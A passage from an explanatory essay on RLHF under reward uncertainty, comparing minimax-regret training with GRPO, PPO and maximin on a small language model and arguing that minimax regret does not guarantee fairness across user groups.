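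They then trained a small language model with half a billion parameters. They used one learned reward for training and a stronger reward model, which they call the gold reward, for evaluation. The two agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms. The figures show each method's highest improvement in gold reward, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold reward |
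|---|---|
| Minimax regret, main version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Maximising the lowest value | 0.79 |

The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 supports the view that guarding against the lowest value is too cautious when rewards are uncertain. The advantage over ordinary training is smaller and depends on the version used, since the simpler one did worse than both GRPO and PPO. The gold reward also came from a model rather than from human judgements.

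None of this shows that minimax regret is fair to groups. Wang and colleagues define the true reward as the average over all users. If half the users value a response at 1 and half at −1, their method treats it the same as one that everybody values at 0. The regret they reduce comes from not knowing the average, so a developer could eliminate it and still leave one group far below its benchmark.

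The change needed to cover groups is small. A developer would replace the set of possible rewards with the list of groups' learned rewards. With a charge for distance, the policy that minimises the largest regret is the one that ordinary RLHF would produce from a weighted average of those rewards,

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w_g\,r_g(y)\Big).$$

The only new step is finding the weights, by raising $w_g$ for whichever group currently has the largest regret. Maximin leads to the same formula with different weights. Menu dependence also enters through the regret-based weights. In the example with $\beta=1$, giving the reference model a 1% chance of R lowers A's weight from 0.47 to 0.43, whereas weights a developer fixed in advance would stay the same.

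Nobody appears to have published a test of minimax regret across user groups with a changing menu, so there is no direct evidence of the size of these shifts in a real language model. Most of what such a test needs already exists. Mukherjee and colleagues define each group's shortfall from its own best policy, and use it to judge how accurately they have learned the groups' rewards. Someone could train a model to minimise the largest of those shortfalls, repeat the training with a different reference model or KL budget, and measure how much each group gains or loses.
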